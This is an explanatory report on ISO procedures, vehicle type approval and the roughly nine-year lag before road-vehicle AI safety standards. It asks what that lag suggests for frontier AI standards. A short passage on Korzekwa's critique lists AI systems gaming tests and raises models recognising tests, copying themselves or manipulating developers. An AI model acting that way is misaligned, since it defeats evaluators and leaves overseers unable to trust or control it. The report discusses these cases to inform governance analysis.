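# Limits of using road-vehicle standards to forecast the lag in frontier AI safety standards

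## What standards, type approval and frontier models are

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance approved by a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). New technologies often reach buyers before any standard covers their safety. Carmakers, for example, sold vehicles with machine learning in them for years before ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in 2024. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, now face a similar delay. The example of cars raises the question of how long that delay will last.

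Part of the wait is procedure, so it helps to know what happens between someone's first suggestion and a published standard.

### How ISO makes a document

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees write the standards. According to *Developing Standards within ISO*, an explainer from ANSI, the American member body, an industry or consumer group that sees the need for a standard takes it to its national body, which takes it to ISO. ISO does not itself decide when a subject needs a standard. The formal rules also let a committee or ISO's chief executive propose a project, but nobody has a duty to propose one when a new technology goes on sale.

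ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, set out the steps in a joint rulebook, the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026.

A committee may begin with a preliminary work item, a stage for subjects that are not yet mature, such as emerging technologies. The formal process starts with a new work item proposal. According to ISO's help pages, national bodies choose which committees to join as participating members. These members vote on the proposal for 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also commit experts to the work, so a proposal with enough votes can still fail for lack of experts.

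The experts then form or join a working group and write a working draft, with no set time limit. Members have eight to 16 weeks to comment on the next version, the committee draft, and drafts keep circulating until the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest. An objector has a right to be heard but no veto.

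After that, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then needs technical changes, the committee normally prepares a final draft, which goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. ISO publishes the standard within six weeks of approval. Procedures differ between standards bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six stages common to ISO, the British Standards Institution, the International Telecommunication Union and the engineers' association IEEE.

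From May 2027, every document carries a stability date. For the first edition of an International Standard, that date is at most five years after publication, and the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the text before then.

### Document types and target times

ISO publishes several kinds of document, and they differ in how much agreement stands behind them.

| Document | When a committee uses it | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan |
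|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The committee can reach full consensus | Two-thirds of participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | No maximum, subject to review |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard is out of reach for now | Two-thirds of participating members | No maximum, subject to review |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | The market has an urgent need | Simple majority of participating members | Six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
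| Technical report | The committee wants to give information, without requirements or recommendations | Simple majority of participating members | No maximum, subject to review |

A PAS is an ISO document that needs less consensus than a full International Standard. ISO's summary of document types describes a PAS as having broader consensus than a technical specification, which seems inconsistent with the voting rules. A PAS is also the quickest route to an ISO document. The only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot, and a committee may adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, so in principle a text written elsewhere could become an ISO document within months. However, a PAS has a weaker status than an International Standard. It may not conflict with an existing International Standard, and ISO permits competing PASs on the same subject.

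In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) announced that every project except a preliminary item must reach the final approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Preliminary items have 24 months to become formal proposals. Committees can no longer choose the shorter 18- and 24-month tracks (ISO, *Update project timeframe*).

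These limits only cover the time until a project reaches the approval stage, so publication comes later. ISO has up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft, members have six weeks to vote, and publication can take six more. A standard that used all the allowed time would be published about three and a half years after the project began, or four and a half with the extension. The shortest time depends mostly on the experts, but the formal steps also set a minimum. One round of comment and two votes take 26 weeks, and if every office used its full allowance for handling the text in between, getting from committee draft to publication would take 80 weeks.

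WATTAgNet, a trade outlet for the poultry and feed industries, reported that the average time to develop and publish an ISO standard fell from 4.2 years in 2001 to 2.7 years in 2009. Those figures are old and cover every subject ISO deals with, so they are weak evidence of how long a standard for a contested new technology would take.

It is uncertain whether tighter deadlines will speed up standards in fast-moving fields. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security predicts that they will lead to less polished documents and fewer forward-looking ones, and names AI security as a field where agreement is especially hard. The writer adds that a national body that dislikes a project could stall it until it misses the deadline and is cancelled. This is one insider's opinion, which the writer describes as somewhat jaundiced,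 and the rules are too new to have tested it.

### Type approval and self-certification

Standards are voluntary. Vehicle law is not, and governments enforce it in two main ways.

Type approval is a government authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle type meets set requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the rules for cars. A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state of its choice. A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, tests the type. If it passes, the authority issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, stating that the vehicle matches the approved type. Approval can also cover a single system or component, so a manufacturer can collect certificates for parts of a vehicle before the whole vehicle is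 approved. Once a type is approved, European Union law lets the manufacturer sell it across the Union.

The United States uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply and the regulator checks afterwards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says it does not certify vehicles itself. In 1971, a builder of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote to the agency about its lamps and mentioned that there was no record of the department's approval. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles and that conformity is the manufacturer's responsibility.

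According to SEMA, the trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, a manufacturer that self-certifies must have a reasonable basis for its declaration, which can be engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation. The test procedures in the federal safety standards are for NHTSA's own checks. NHTSA (2020) restated that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that those procedures can be run on it, which matters for unusual designs.

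A voluntary standard can acquire force in either system. Legislators or regulators may refer to it in a rule. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the relevant law once the EU has cited that standard. A carmaker can also require its suppliers to follow a standard as a condition of getting the order, even if the law doesn't require it. Courts can give a standard force too. SEMA, a trade association, warns its members that if they ignore an industry standard that covers their product, they risk product liability claims, and NHTSA could find the product unsafe. This is advice, not a court ruling, but it shows why companies take voluntary standards seriously. A standard may therefore start to bind companies years after it is published.

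### What a frontier model is

Most people encounter frontier models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot is an app or website, and the model behind it is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a sequence of text, images or sound.

A developer produces the weights in two broad phases. During pre-training, an algorithm runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting huge quantities of text and other data. The developer does not program the resulting abilities individually and discovers many of them only by testing. During post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and practice on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Post-training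 turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

Developers test a model during training and before release. Some tests measure skill, and others look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Specialists called red-teamers try to get round the model's refusals, and some developers also give outside groups or government institutes early access. Several companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them.

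A company can release a model through its own app, sell access to other firms that build products on it, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. A company that keeps the weights to itself can change the service at any time. It can add a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions, or connect tools such as a web browser so that the model can carry out tasks as an agent. It can also replace the weights with a new version, which the leading developers do several times a year.

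Anyone drafting a standard for frontier models first faces the awkward question of whether it should cover the weights, the service around them, or the product that another firm builds on top.

### Standards lag and its two parts

The standards lag is the time from first commercial use of a technology to the first standard that covers its safety. It has two parts:

standards lag = time to start + drafting time

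Time to start is the part of the lag before anyone begins to write the standard, and drafting time runs from then to publication. Suppose a technology goes on sale in 2020, a committee begins writing a standard in 2026, and ISO publishes it in 2029. The lag is nine years, with six years of time to start and three of drafting time. Halving the drafting time would shorten the lag by only a year and a half.

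ISO's deadlines limit only drafting time, to roughly three and a half to four and a half years for any project that isn't cancelled. Nothing limits the time before a project starts, and if ISO cancels a late project, someone has to propose the subject again before work can restart. A forecast based only on ISO's target times therefore covers only drafting time.

Measuring either part takes some judgement. The most convenient marker for the start of writing is the approval of the new project, because ISO's planning chart counts time from then. The true start is earlier if the committee had already written an outline as a preliminary item. First commercial use is even harder to date for frontier models, because the term refers to whichever models are most capable at the time. OpenAI began to offer paid access to GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Choosing one date over the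 other changes the measured lag by about two years.

### The differences people draw between cars and frontier models

Those who doubt that the automotive lag carries over to frontier AI usually start with the difference in pace. A vehicle design takes years to develop and stays in production for years more, whereas an AI developer may replace its leading model within months. They also point out that the approval systems described above existed long before machine learning reached cars and now include a UN regulation on automated driving, while frontier models arrived without an equivalent.

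Many carmakers and suppliers across many countries have a stake in a vehicle standard, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The harms also differ. A driving system endangers people through crashes, and its makers design it for particular roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, known as its operational design domain. A frontier model has no such fixed use, and the feared harms range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to loss of human control over the model itself.

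People also disagree about which documents would end the lag. For cars, they generally count those from ISO and similar bodies. For frontier AI, some would also count company safety frameworks or a code of practice, which gives detailed guidance on meeting a legal duty and is written through a faster, looser process than a formal standard.

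## How long road-vehicle standards took to cover machine learning

Comparisons between cars and frontier AI usually imply a lag of about nine years. This is the time from October 2015, when Tesla released its Autopilot driver-assistance software, to December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. ISO opened the project nearly six years after Autopilot's release, then took just over three years to write and approve the document. Other defensible start and end dates give lags from half a year to more than 14 years.

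### The first production cars with learned perception

Machine learning reached ordinary cars mainly through cameras for driver assistance. A leading supplier was Mobileye, an Israeli company that also makes EyeQ, the chip that processes the images. In *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*, slides from a 2015 summer course, Mobileye co-founder Amnon Shashua described two functions the company was building with deep neural networks. These many-layered models learn from examples instead of following rules an engineer has written.

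One function labels every pixel of the camera image to work out where the car can drive. This helps with kerbs, barriers and guard rails, which a system that draws boxes around objects handles badly. The other predicts the car's path from the whole scene, so it doesn't depend only on lane markings. Shashua acknowledged that the networks were very large and needed huge training sets, and that academic research on labelling pixels was still sketchy.

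Mobileye (2015) told investors on 3 November that it had "recently released" both functions. CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015) reports that up to 60,000 Model S owners could download Tesla's new software from 14 October. The software let the cars steer within a motorway lane and match their speed to the traffic. Shashua's slides list hands-free highway driving as already available on Tesla, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Implementing Mobileye's Autopilot Quicker Than Anyone Else* (2015) also attributes the technology to Mobileye.

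The date of October 2015 for the first deep network sold in a car is therefore inferred from several sources, since neither company announced it. It is unlikely to be off by more than several months, because Mobileye described the functions as new that autumn.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as learned perception. Mobileye's older cameras probably used simpler kinds of machine learning, since Shashua describes computer vision and machine learning as going together. The first EyeQ chip dates from 2007, and the company had supplied a million by the end of 2012. Volvo's S60 went on sale in May 2010 with automatic emergency braking. Counting from 2007 would make the lag to ISO/PAS 8800 about 17 years, but 2015 is a closer comparison because frontier models are also deep neural networks.

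### The first driverless services

Autopilot left the driver responsible for the car. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was the first to sell rides without a driver, and it reached that point in stages.

Waymo launched its commercial service, Waymo One, in December 2018, with trained drivers supervising the cars at first (Waymo, 2018). In summer 2019, according to The Star's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides for all Arizona customers* (2020), the company began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers, under non-disclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020, it opened the driverless service to the public in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). It said that it had been running paid driverless rides for the past year, and that they made up 5–10% of its rides in 2020.

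By Waymo's account, paid driverless rides began around October 2019. These rides count as first commercial use, although the public could not book one until a year later.

### What each document covered

Engineers grade automated driving by level. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, it drives itself under set conditions but can signal the driver to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver within its operational design domain. Several of the documents apply only to some of these levels.

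| Document | Published | Subject | Treatment of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011, revised 2018 | Danger from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Assumes conventional hardware and software |
| ISO 21448 | PAS in January 2019, full standard in 2022 | Danger from systems that work as built but perform too poorly, and from misuse | Covers limits of AI components; the 2022 text has an annex section on machine learning |
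| UL 4600 | April 2020 | The safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision | One topic among many |
| ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020 | Developing and testing automated driving systems | An annex on deep neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI in safety-related systems of production vehicles | The whole document |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Safety of level 3 and 4 driving systems | Planned with an annex on AI |

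ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a coding mistake. A neural network can have no such fault and still miss a pedestrian because nothing in its training examples resembled the scene. ISO 21448 covers that kind of shortfall. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses a case study of a model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge to explain that engineers may now need more than one of these standards, depending on the function.

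ISO had addressed AI in cars well before 2024. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the first version of ISO 21448, a publicly available specification (PAS), as dealing with the performance limits of sensors and AI components. The PAS applied only up to level 2 automation, which included Tesla's Autopilot.

This early guidance did not satisfy the industry. In *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, slides from General Motors' research division, Ramesh (2024) noted that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both had appendices on AI but complained of a lack of standards for developing and validating it. Carmakers and suppliers relied on internal guidelines. Ramesh wrote that existing safety processes assumed traditional software development and set hardly any requirements for training and test data. General Motors had a direct interest in the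 problem because the Mobileye camera in its Super Cruise system used machine learning.

UL, an American standards organisation, wrote UL 4600 for vehicles with no human supervisor. It requires the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address any machine learning in the vehicle. UL published the standard within about six months of Waymo's first paid driverless rides, so work on it almost certainly began before those rides did.

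ISO's first document on driverless technology, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020), has a 12-page annex on using deep neural networks in safety-related parts of a driving system. But it is only a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO withdrew it on 29 April 2025.

Its successor, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), came out on the same day. According to ISO, it exempts any driving system already in operation or under development at the time. The robotaxis on the road in early 2025 therefore fall outside it, so the lag did not end for them with publication. By December 2025, ISO had marked the document for revision.

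ISO/PAS 8800 was the first ISO document devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles. It applies to any safety-related system that uses AI in a production vehicle, including driver-assistance systems and those in driverless cars. ISO says it concentrates on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

### Six years to start and three to write

ISO registered ISO/PAS 8800 as a new project on 10 September 2021. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the same date. ISO published the document on 13 December 2024. With October 2015 as the start, the sum is:

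9.2 years of standards lag = 5.9 years of time to start + 3.3 years of drafting time

Time to start thus made up almost two-thirds of the lag.

The boundary between the two parts is less sharp than the dates suggest. Before September 2021, someone had to write ISO's proposal and national bodies had to vote on it. Experts had also drafted some of the relevant material earlier, since the proposal says the new document would harmonise ideas from annexes to ISO 21448 and ISO/TR 4804.

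Between 2015 and 2021, ISO revised ISO 26262, wrote the first version of ISO 21448 and published ISO/TR 4804. The industry may have recognized only through this work that AI needed its own document, though the proposal does not explain the timing.

Two weeks after registering the project, ISO (2021) presented it to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, which asked for updates. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, reported that the project, ISO/PAS 8800, was at the internal draft stage and expected publication by March 2024. It was published about nine months after that date.

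Simkin's slides are dated 13 March 2023, although they sit in a web folder labelled December 2021. Simkin expected the document within a year of the slides, but it took 21 months. If the slides had been from December 2021, the nine-month slip would have been a modest error in a forecast more than two years ahead.

Ramesh's slides set out the working group's timetable for 2023 almost month by month, with two rounds of comments and revisions followed by an approval ballot in January and February 2024. According to ISO, the ballot actually opened on 21 August 2024 and closed on 16 October, so the project was already more than seven months late when voting began. The vote took the standard eight weeks, and publication followed about eight weeks later.

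So nearly all the delay came from writing the text and resolving comments on it. One possible cause is that the proposal called for building on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety that was still unfinished. Simkin expected that report in spring 2023, but it came out in January 2024. The document's length, 172 pages in its final form, may also have contributed.

Thirty-nine months is slow for what is supposed to be ISO's quick route, and longer than the 2009 average for ISO standards that WATTAgNet reported. The document reached the ballot about three weeks short of 36 months, so it would only just have met the limit that ISO introduced in 2026. ISO/TS 5083 slipped further. Simkin expected it by the end of 2023, but it appeared 16 months later.

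Survey papers are a poor source for these dates. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (April 2025) listed ISO/PAS 8800 as under development, although ISO had published it four months earlier.

### The full standard is at an early stage

ISO has listed the PAS as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. The same catalogue entry shows that ISO abandoned two preliminary items for a two-part revision of the PAS. By 3 March 2026, ISO had a preliminary item for a full International Standard instead, so the committee seems to be aiming for the stronger type of document.

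That work became a formal project on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO 8800-1) will define the terms and concepts for the series. *Part 2* (ISO 8800-2) will set general requirements and describe a safety life cycle for AI. Both are at stage 20.00, which means the committee has added them to its work programme and experts can begin a working draft.

ISO's time limits give a rough idea of when the two parts might appear. A committee that used all the time allowed would publish them in spring 2030, or in spring 2031 with an extension. If they take exactly as long as the PAS did, they will come out in January 2030.

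ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit in December 2030, which gives the committee another reason to keep to the schedule. If the new standard needed its full extension, carmakers could go some months without a current ISO document on AI safety.

Even then, Part 2 might not fully cover machine learning. It will apply to any AI technology, but ISO says later parts will add detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning. Those requirements could therefore come after 2030. The same working group began a report in June 2026 on how to apply the existing PAS, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

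### How the choice of dates changes the lag

The table below gives the lag from two starting points to five possible endpoints. Where a document does not apply to a kind of vehicle, there is no lag to measure.

| End of the lag | From October 2015 (deep networks in driver assistance) | From about October 2019 (paid driverless rides) |
|---|---|---|
| First version of ISO 21448, January 2019 | About 3 years | Outside its scope |
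| UL 4600, April 2020 | Outside its scope | About half a year |
| ISO/TR 4804, December 2020 | Outside its scope | Just over 1 year |
| ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024 | About 9 years | About 5 years |
| ISO 8800-1 and 8800-2, if published in spring 2030 | About 14½ years | About 10½ years |

The familiar nine-year figure is the time from the first deep networks in production cars to the publication of ISO/PAS 8800. These endpoints are reasonable because Autopilot brought deep networks to tens of thousands of ordinary buyers, and ISO/PAS 8800 was the first ISO document to address AI safety across the whole vehicle.

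But the pair sets a high bar for the end of the lag and a low one for the start. Driver assistance counts as first use, even though a human was supposed to catch the system's mistakes, while the guidance in the first version of ISO 21448 doesn't count as coverage. The lag would be about three years if that guidance counted, and more than 11 years so far, with no end yet, if coverage required a full International Standard.

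The lag for driverless cars depends heavily on whether UL 4600 counts. It meets the usual definition of a standard because a recognised body published it, and it appeared before the general public could ride in a driverless Waymo. But it comes from a single American organisation and has only limited material on machine learning, so one could argue for excluding it. Without it, the lag rises from half a year to just over one year if a technical report counts, or to about five years if it doesn't.

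ISO opened the ISO/PAS 8800 project about two years after the first paid driverless rides and nearly six years after Autopilot, so the delay before work began depends on which event is used as the start date. The drafting time is three and a quarter years either way, which makes it the more reliable number, although it describes only one document.

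## Three readings: too short, too long, or no guide at all

If frontier AI followed cars exactly, a dedicated ISO document would appear 9.2 years after first commercial use, which is 2029 counting from paid access to GPT-3 or early 2032 counting from ChatGPT. That lag may be too short for frontier AI, too long, or no guide at all. Few authors put a number on the lag, so the case for each reading is mostly an inference from what they say about cars, AI models or regulation.

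### Why anyone compares cars with language models

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, agreed in late 2021 to become senior safety adviser at NHTSA. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both guess from patterns in their training data, without understanding the situation they are in. A language model guesses the next word, and a driving system guesses what is in the scene and how to steer around it.

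Cummings finds similar weaknesses in self-driving cars and language models. Their failures are hard to predict. Some cars brake hard for no obvious reason, and a language model may answer differently when someone reorders the words of a prompt. Both also need maintenance as the world changes. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its model had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary one.

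If Cummings is right, standards writers face much the same technical problem in both fields. They can't trace a learned system's behaviour back to an engineer's written requirements, as older safety standards call for. This is a reason to think drafting will be about as hard for frontier models as it was for cars, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone will start. Cummings was arguing for more regulation, not predicting when standards would arrive.

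Cummings also drew a contrast in 2023 between language models, which may produce nonsense, and cars, which can kill. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, already lists large-scale cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons among the things frontier systems may soon make possible.

### The case that nine years is too short

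The argument for a longer lag runs as follows:

1. Committees need years to agree on a text. ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months by ISO's quick route.
2. AI developers replace their leading models several times a year, so requirements that fit one model may not fit the models on sale when the document comes out.
3. A frontier model can serve almost any purpose, so a committee cannot limit its work to a known set of operating conditions.
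4. In most places, no authority has to approve a frontier model before release. Developers can sell without a standard and have less reason to start writing one.
5. Work on frontier standards will therefore start later and take longer than it did for cars.

The threshold in SB 1047, a California bill, is a technical rule that has already aged badly. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan explain was a rough proxy for the next generation of powerful models. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which performs better the more computing power it spends thinking about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Although SB 1047 was a bill rather than a standard, a standards committee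 that had chosen the same threshold would have had the same problem.

However, a committee can avoid much of this by writing about how developers should work instead of describing the models. ISO/PAS 8800 does something similar by leaving out the details of particular machine-learning methods. The premise about approval is also weaker than it looks, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and Tesla released Autopilot without waiting for an AI standard.

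### The case that nine years is too long

The automotive lag could also be too long a forecast, because almost two-thirds of it passed before work on the standard began. If ISO had started its project in October 2015 and worked at the same speed, the lag would have been only the 3.3 years it spent drafting. Frontier AI standards could therefore have a shorter lag if committees start sooner, even if they write no faster.

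Political attention is one reason to expect an earlier start. Cummings asked a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, but the government did not act, even after a driver died using Autopilot a few weeks later. By contrast, California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

The small number of developers could also make AI standards faster to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. These firms can afford to send experts to committees, and so few companies should make fewer conflicting demands than a worldwide industry of carmakers and suppliers. Several already publish frontier safety frameworks, which a committee could use as a starting point.

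Each step is plausible but uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the number of firms to explain whom a law should cover, and they make no claim about how quickly those firms would agree. Political attention can also produce deadlock, as the veto of SB 1047 suggests.

Another problem with the most optimistic version is that if drafting had started immediately after ChatGPT's launch and taken 3.3 years, a standard would have been finished by about February 2026, so anyone who holds that view now has to point to one. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) dates to December 2023. If it counts, the lag from ChatGPT was only 13 months. But it applies to organisations that use or develop any kind of AI and was not written for the dangers particular to frontier models, so most people who worry about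 those dangers would probably not accept it.

### Why cars may be the wrong model

Both cases start from the automotive lag and adjust it up or down. Some arguments about AI governance count against using it as a starting point.

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises proposals that treat AI like an ordinary product, which a company builds, tests, and then either releases or sends back for more work. This approach makes sense for a car with a faulty brake line, which endangers the public only once it is on the road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI for two reasons.

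One is that nobody can yet reliably judge a finished AI system by testing it. Korzekwa gives examples of systems that passed a test without doing what their makers wanted:

- A program that sorted images scored very well because it had learned to tell which database each image came from, by timing how long the image took to load.
- A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.
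- Simulated organisms evolved to recognise the environment in which a researcher tested them for fast reproduction. They stopped reproducing there and carried on elsewhere.

The other reason is that advanced AI could do harm before release, and a check at the point of sale would come too late to prevent it. A system in training might copy itself to other computers or manipulate the people developing it.

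Korzekwa does not discuss how long standards take, but both points affect the lag. If reliable tests don't exist, a committee can finish a standard that has no trustworthy pass mark, and the wait for effective coverage depends on research as much as on procedure. If the danger begins during development, a lag measured from first commercial use omits part of the unprotected period.

Cars share part of the testing problem with AI models. Nobody can test a driving system on every scene it will meet, but ISO still published ISO/PAS 8800. Standards can require evidence and good practice where no decisive test exists. The difference is that a capable model might behave well because it recognises the test, which is not a worry with a camera that detects pedestrians. Korzekwa's examples of this come from small experimental systems, and he accepts that rules like those for product safety may be a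 useful part of AI governance, especially early on.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a related conclusion by comparing drug regulation with financial regulation. They want frontier AI law to apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. American drug rules apply to individual products, since a drug takes years to develop and its maker rarely does anything after shipping that makes it more dangerous. Many rules for banks and insurers apply to the whole firm, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

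They argue that frontier developers are more like banks. Some of the risks they describe don't come from any one model. A foreign state might steal an algorithmic secret, an insider might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish its own internal checks. As an illustration, they suggest the law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They expect frontier firms to change far more slowly than their models do.

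If they are right, the time ISO took to write a document about vehicle systems may be a poor precedent, and the history of bank supervision might be a better one. But the same argument undermines the case for a longer lag, because a standard on a developer's procedures would not need rewriting for every new model. Cars also fit the product category less neatly than drugs do, because a carmaker can change a car's risk long after selling it, as Tesla did with its Autopilot download.

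### Forecasting from a single case

Even if cars are a fair comparison, they are only one. Reference class forecasting means predicting an outcome from the results of similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to the costs of large construction projects.

The forecaster first chooses a group of comparable cases, called the reference class, and looks at how their outcomes were spread. The forecaster then places the new case in the middle of that spread and moves it only if there is good evidence that it differs from the rest. A city planning a tram line, for example, would look at how far earlier tram lines went over budget before trusting its own engineers' estimate.

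If cars are the only case in the reference class, they suggest a middle value for the lag but give no information about its spread, so the forecaster has to assume a spread.

Suppose that the logarithms of the lags in different fields follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.693, so that the lags themselves follow a lognormal distribution. About two-thirds of fields would then have a lag between half and twice the typical one. Nobody knows the typical lag, and the only evidence about it is the nine-year lag for cars.

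There are two sources of error in carrying the nine years over to frontier AI. Cars may have been unusually fast or slow, and frontier AI may be unusually fast or slow too. If these errors are independent, their variances add:

standard deviation of the forecast = √(0.693² + 0.693²) = 0.98

On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is 1.645 × 0.98 = 1.61. Turning the logarithm back into a ratio gives e^1.61, which is about 5. The 90% range therefore runs from nine years divided by five to nine years multiplied by five:

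about 2 years to about 45 years

The range depends heavily on the assumed spread between fields. If fields typically differed by a factor of 1.5, the range would be about 3½ to 23 years. With a factor of three, it would run from less than a year to 116 years. Better knowledge of the typical lag would help less than one might expect. Even if it were known to be nine years, a factor of two between fields would still leave a range of about 3 to 28 years.

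The calculation also implies that frontier AI's lag is equally likely to be shorter or longer than nine years, so the automotive record alone gives no reason to prefer "too short" to "too long". Choosing between them requires evidence about how the two fields differ.

The four years since ChatGPT's launch are one piece of such evidence. If no document published so far counts as covering frontier models, the shortest lags are no longer possible, and the middle estimate rises from nine years to about 11½.

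### Medical devices took about as long as cars

More fields would make a better reference class. Medical devices are a useful addition because their makers, like carmakers, adopted deep learning in the mid-2010s and work with long-established ISO safety standards.

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between September 1995 and the end of 2025. Only 42 were authorised before 2016, which they treat as the year deep-learning devices arrived. The earliest device in the table in *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms* is Arterys Cardio DL, deep-learning software for analysing heart scans, dated November 2016. Authorisation dates are the closest available substitute for sale dates.

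Guidance came in stages, starting with a consensus report that the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, wrote in 2022. According to AAMI (2023), the report was the first AI-related guidance that the FDA recognised as suitable for meeting its requirements. AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) then turned it into a joint guide, which both had published by June 2023. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) traces the project back to workshops in both countries and two white papers, and says the writers always hoped it would become the basis for international guidance.

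It did three years later, in June 2026, when ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying the general risk-management standard for medical devices to machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the specification builds on the AAMI guide and adds no new requirements to the general standard.

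The medical lag, from the first deep-learning device to the first dedicated ISO document, was 9.6 years, close to the 9.2 years for cars. This somewhat supports treating nine years as typical, but the two figures are not fully independent. Deep learning became commercially useful in both fields at about the same time, and both committees worked under the same ISO procedures. A general delay in ISO's response to deep learning could explain both lags.

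Like the automotive lag, the medical lag depends on the dates chosen. It falls to between five and six years if AAMI's 2022 report counts, and rises to almost 31 years if measured from the first AI device in 1995.

The people who wrote the medical guidance knew it would date quickly. Schmitt (2024), in *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage*, interviewed two of them, both employees of the electronics company Philips. Pat Baird described the AAMI guide as "a snapshot in time" and said generative AI had hardly been around when they wrote it. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the ISO working group, said video meetings had sped up drafting but did not expect the 12-week ballots to get shorter. In December 2024, the ISO document seemed likely to appear in 2025, but it came out in June 2026.

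ISO's document excludes medical devices that use large language models or generative AI, so those devices still have no ISO guidance of this type. The committee spent years on machine learning but left out the kind that most resembles frontier models. This is probably the best evidence from medical-device standards for a longer lag in frontier AI safety standards.

### Aviation began writing before it had a product

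Aviation followed a very different course. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, set up an AI working group, WG-114, in June 2019. According to EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019), the group was to produce a first report within six months on where existing standards fell short. WG-114 works jointly with G-34, a committee of the American engineering body SAE International.

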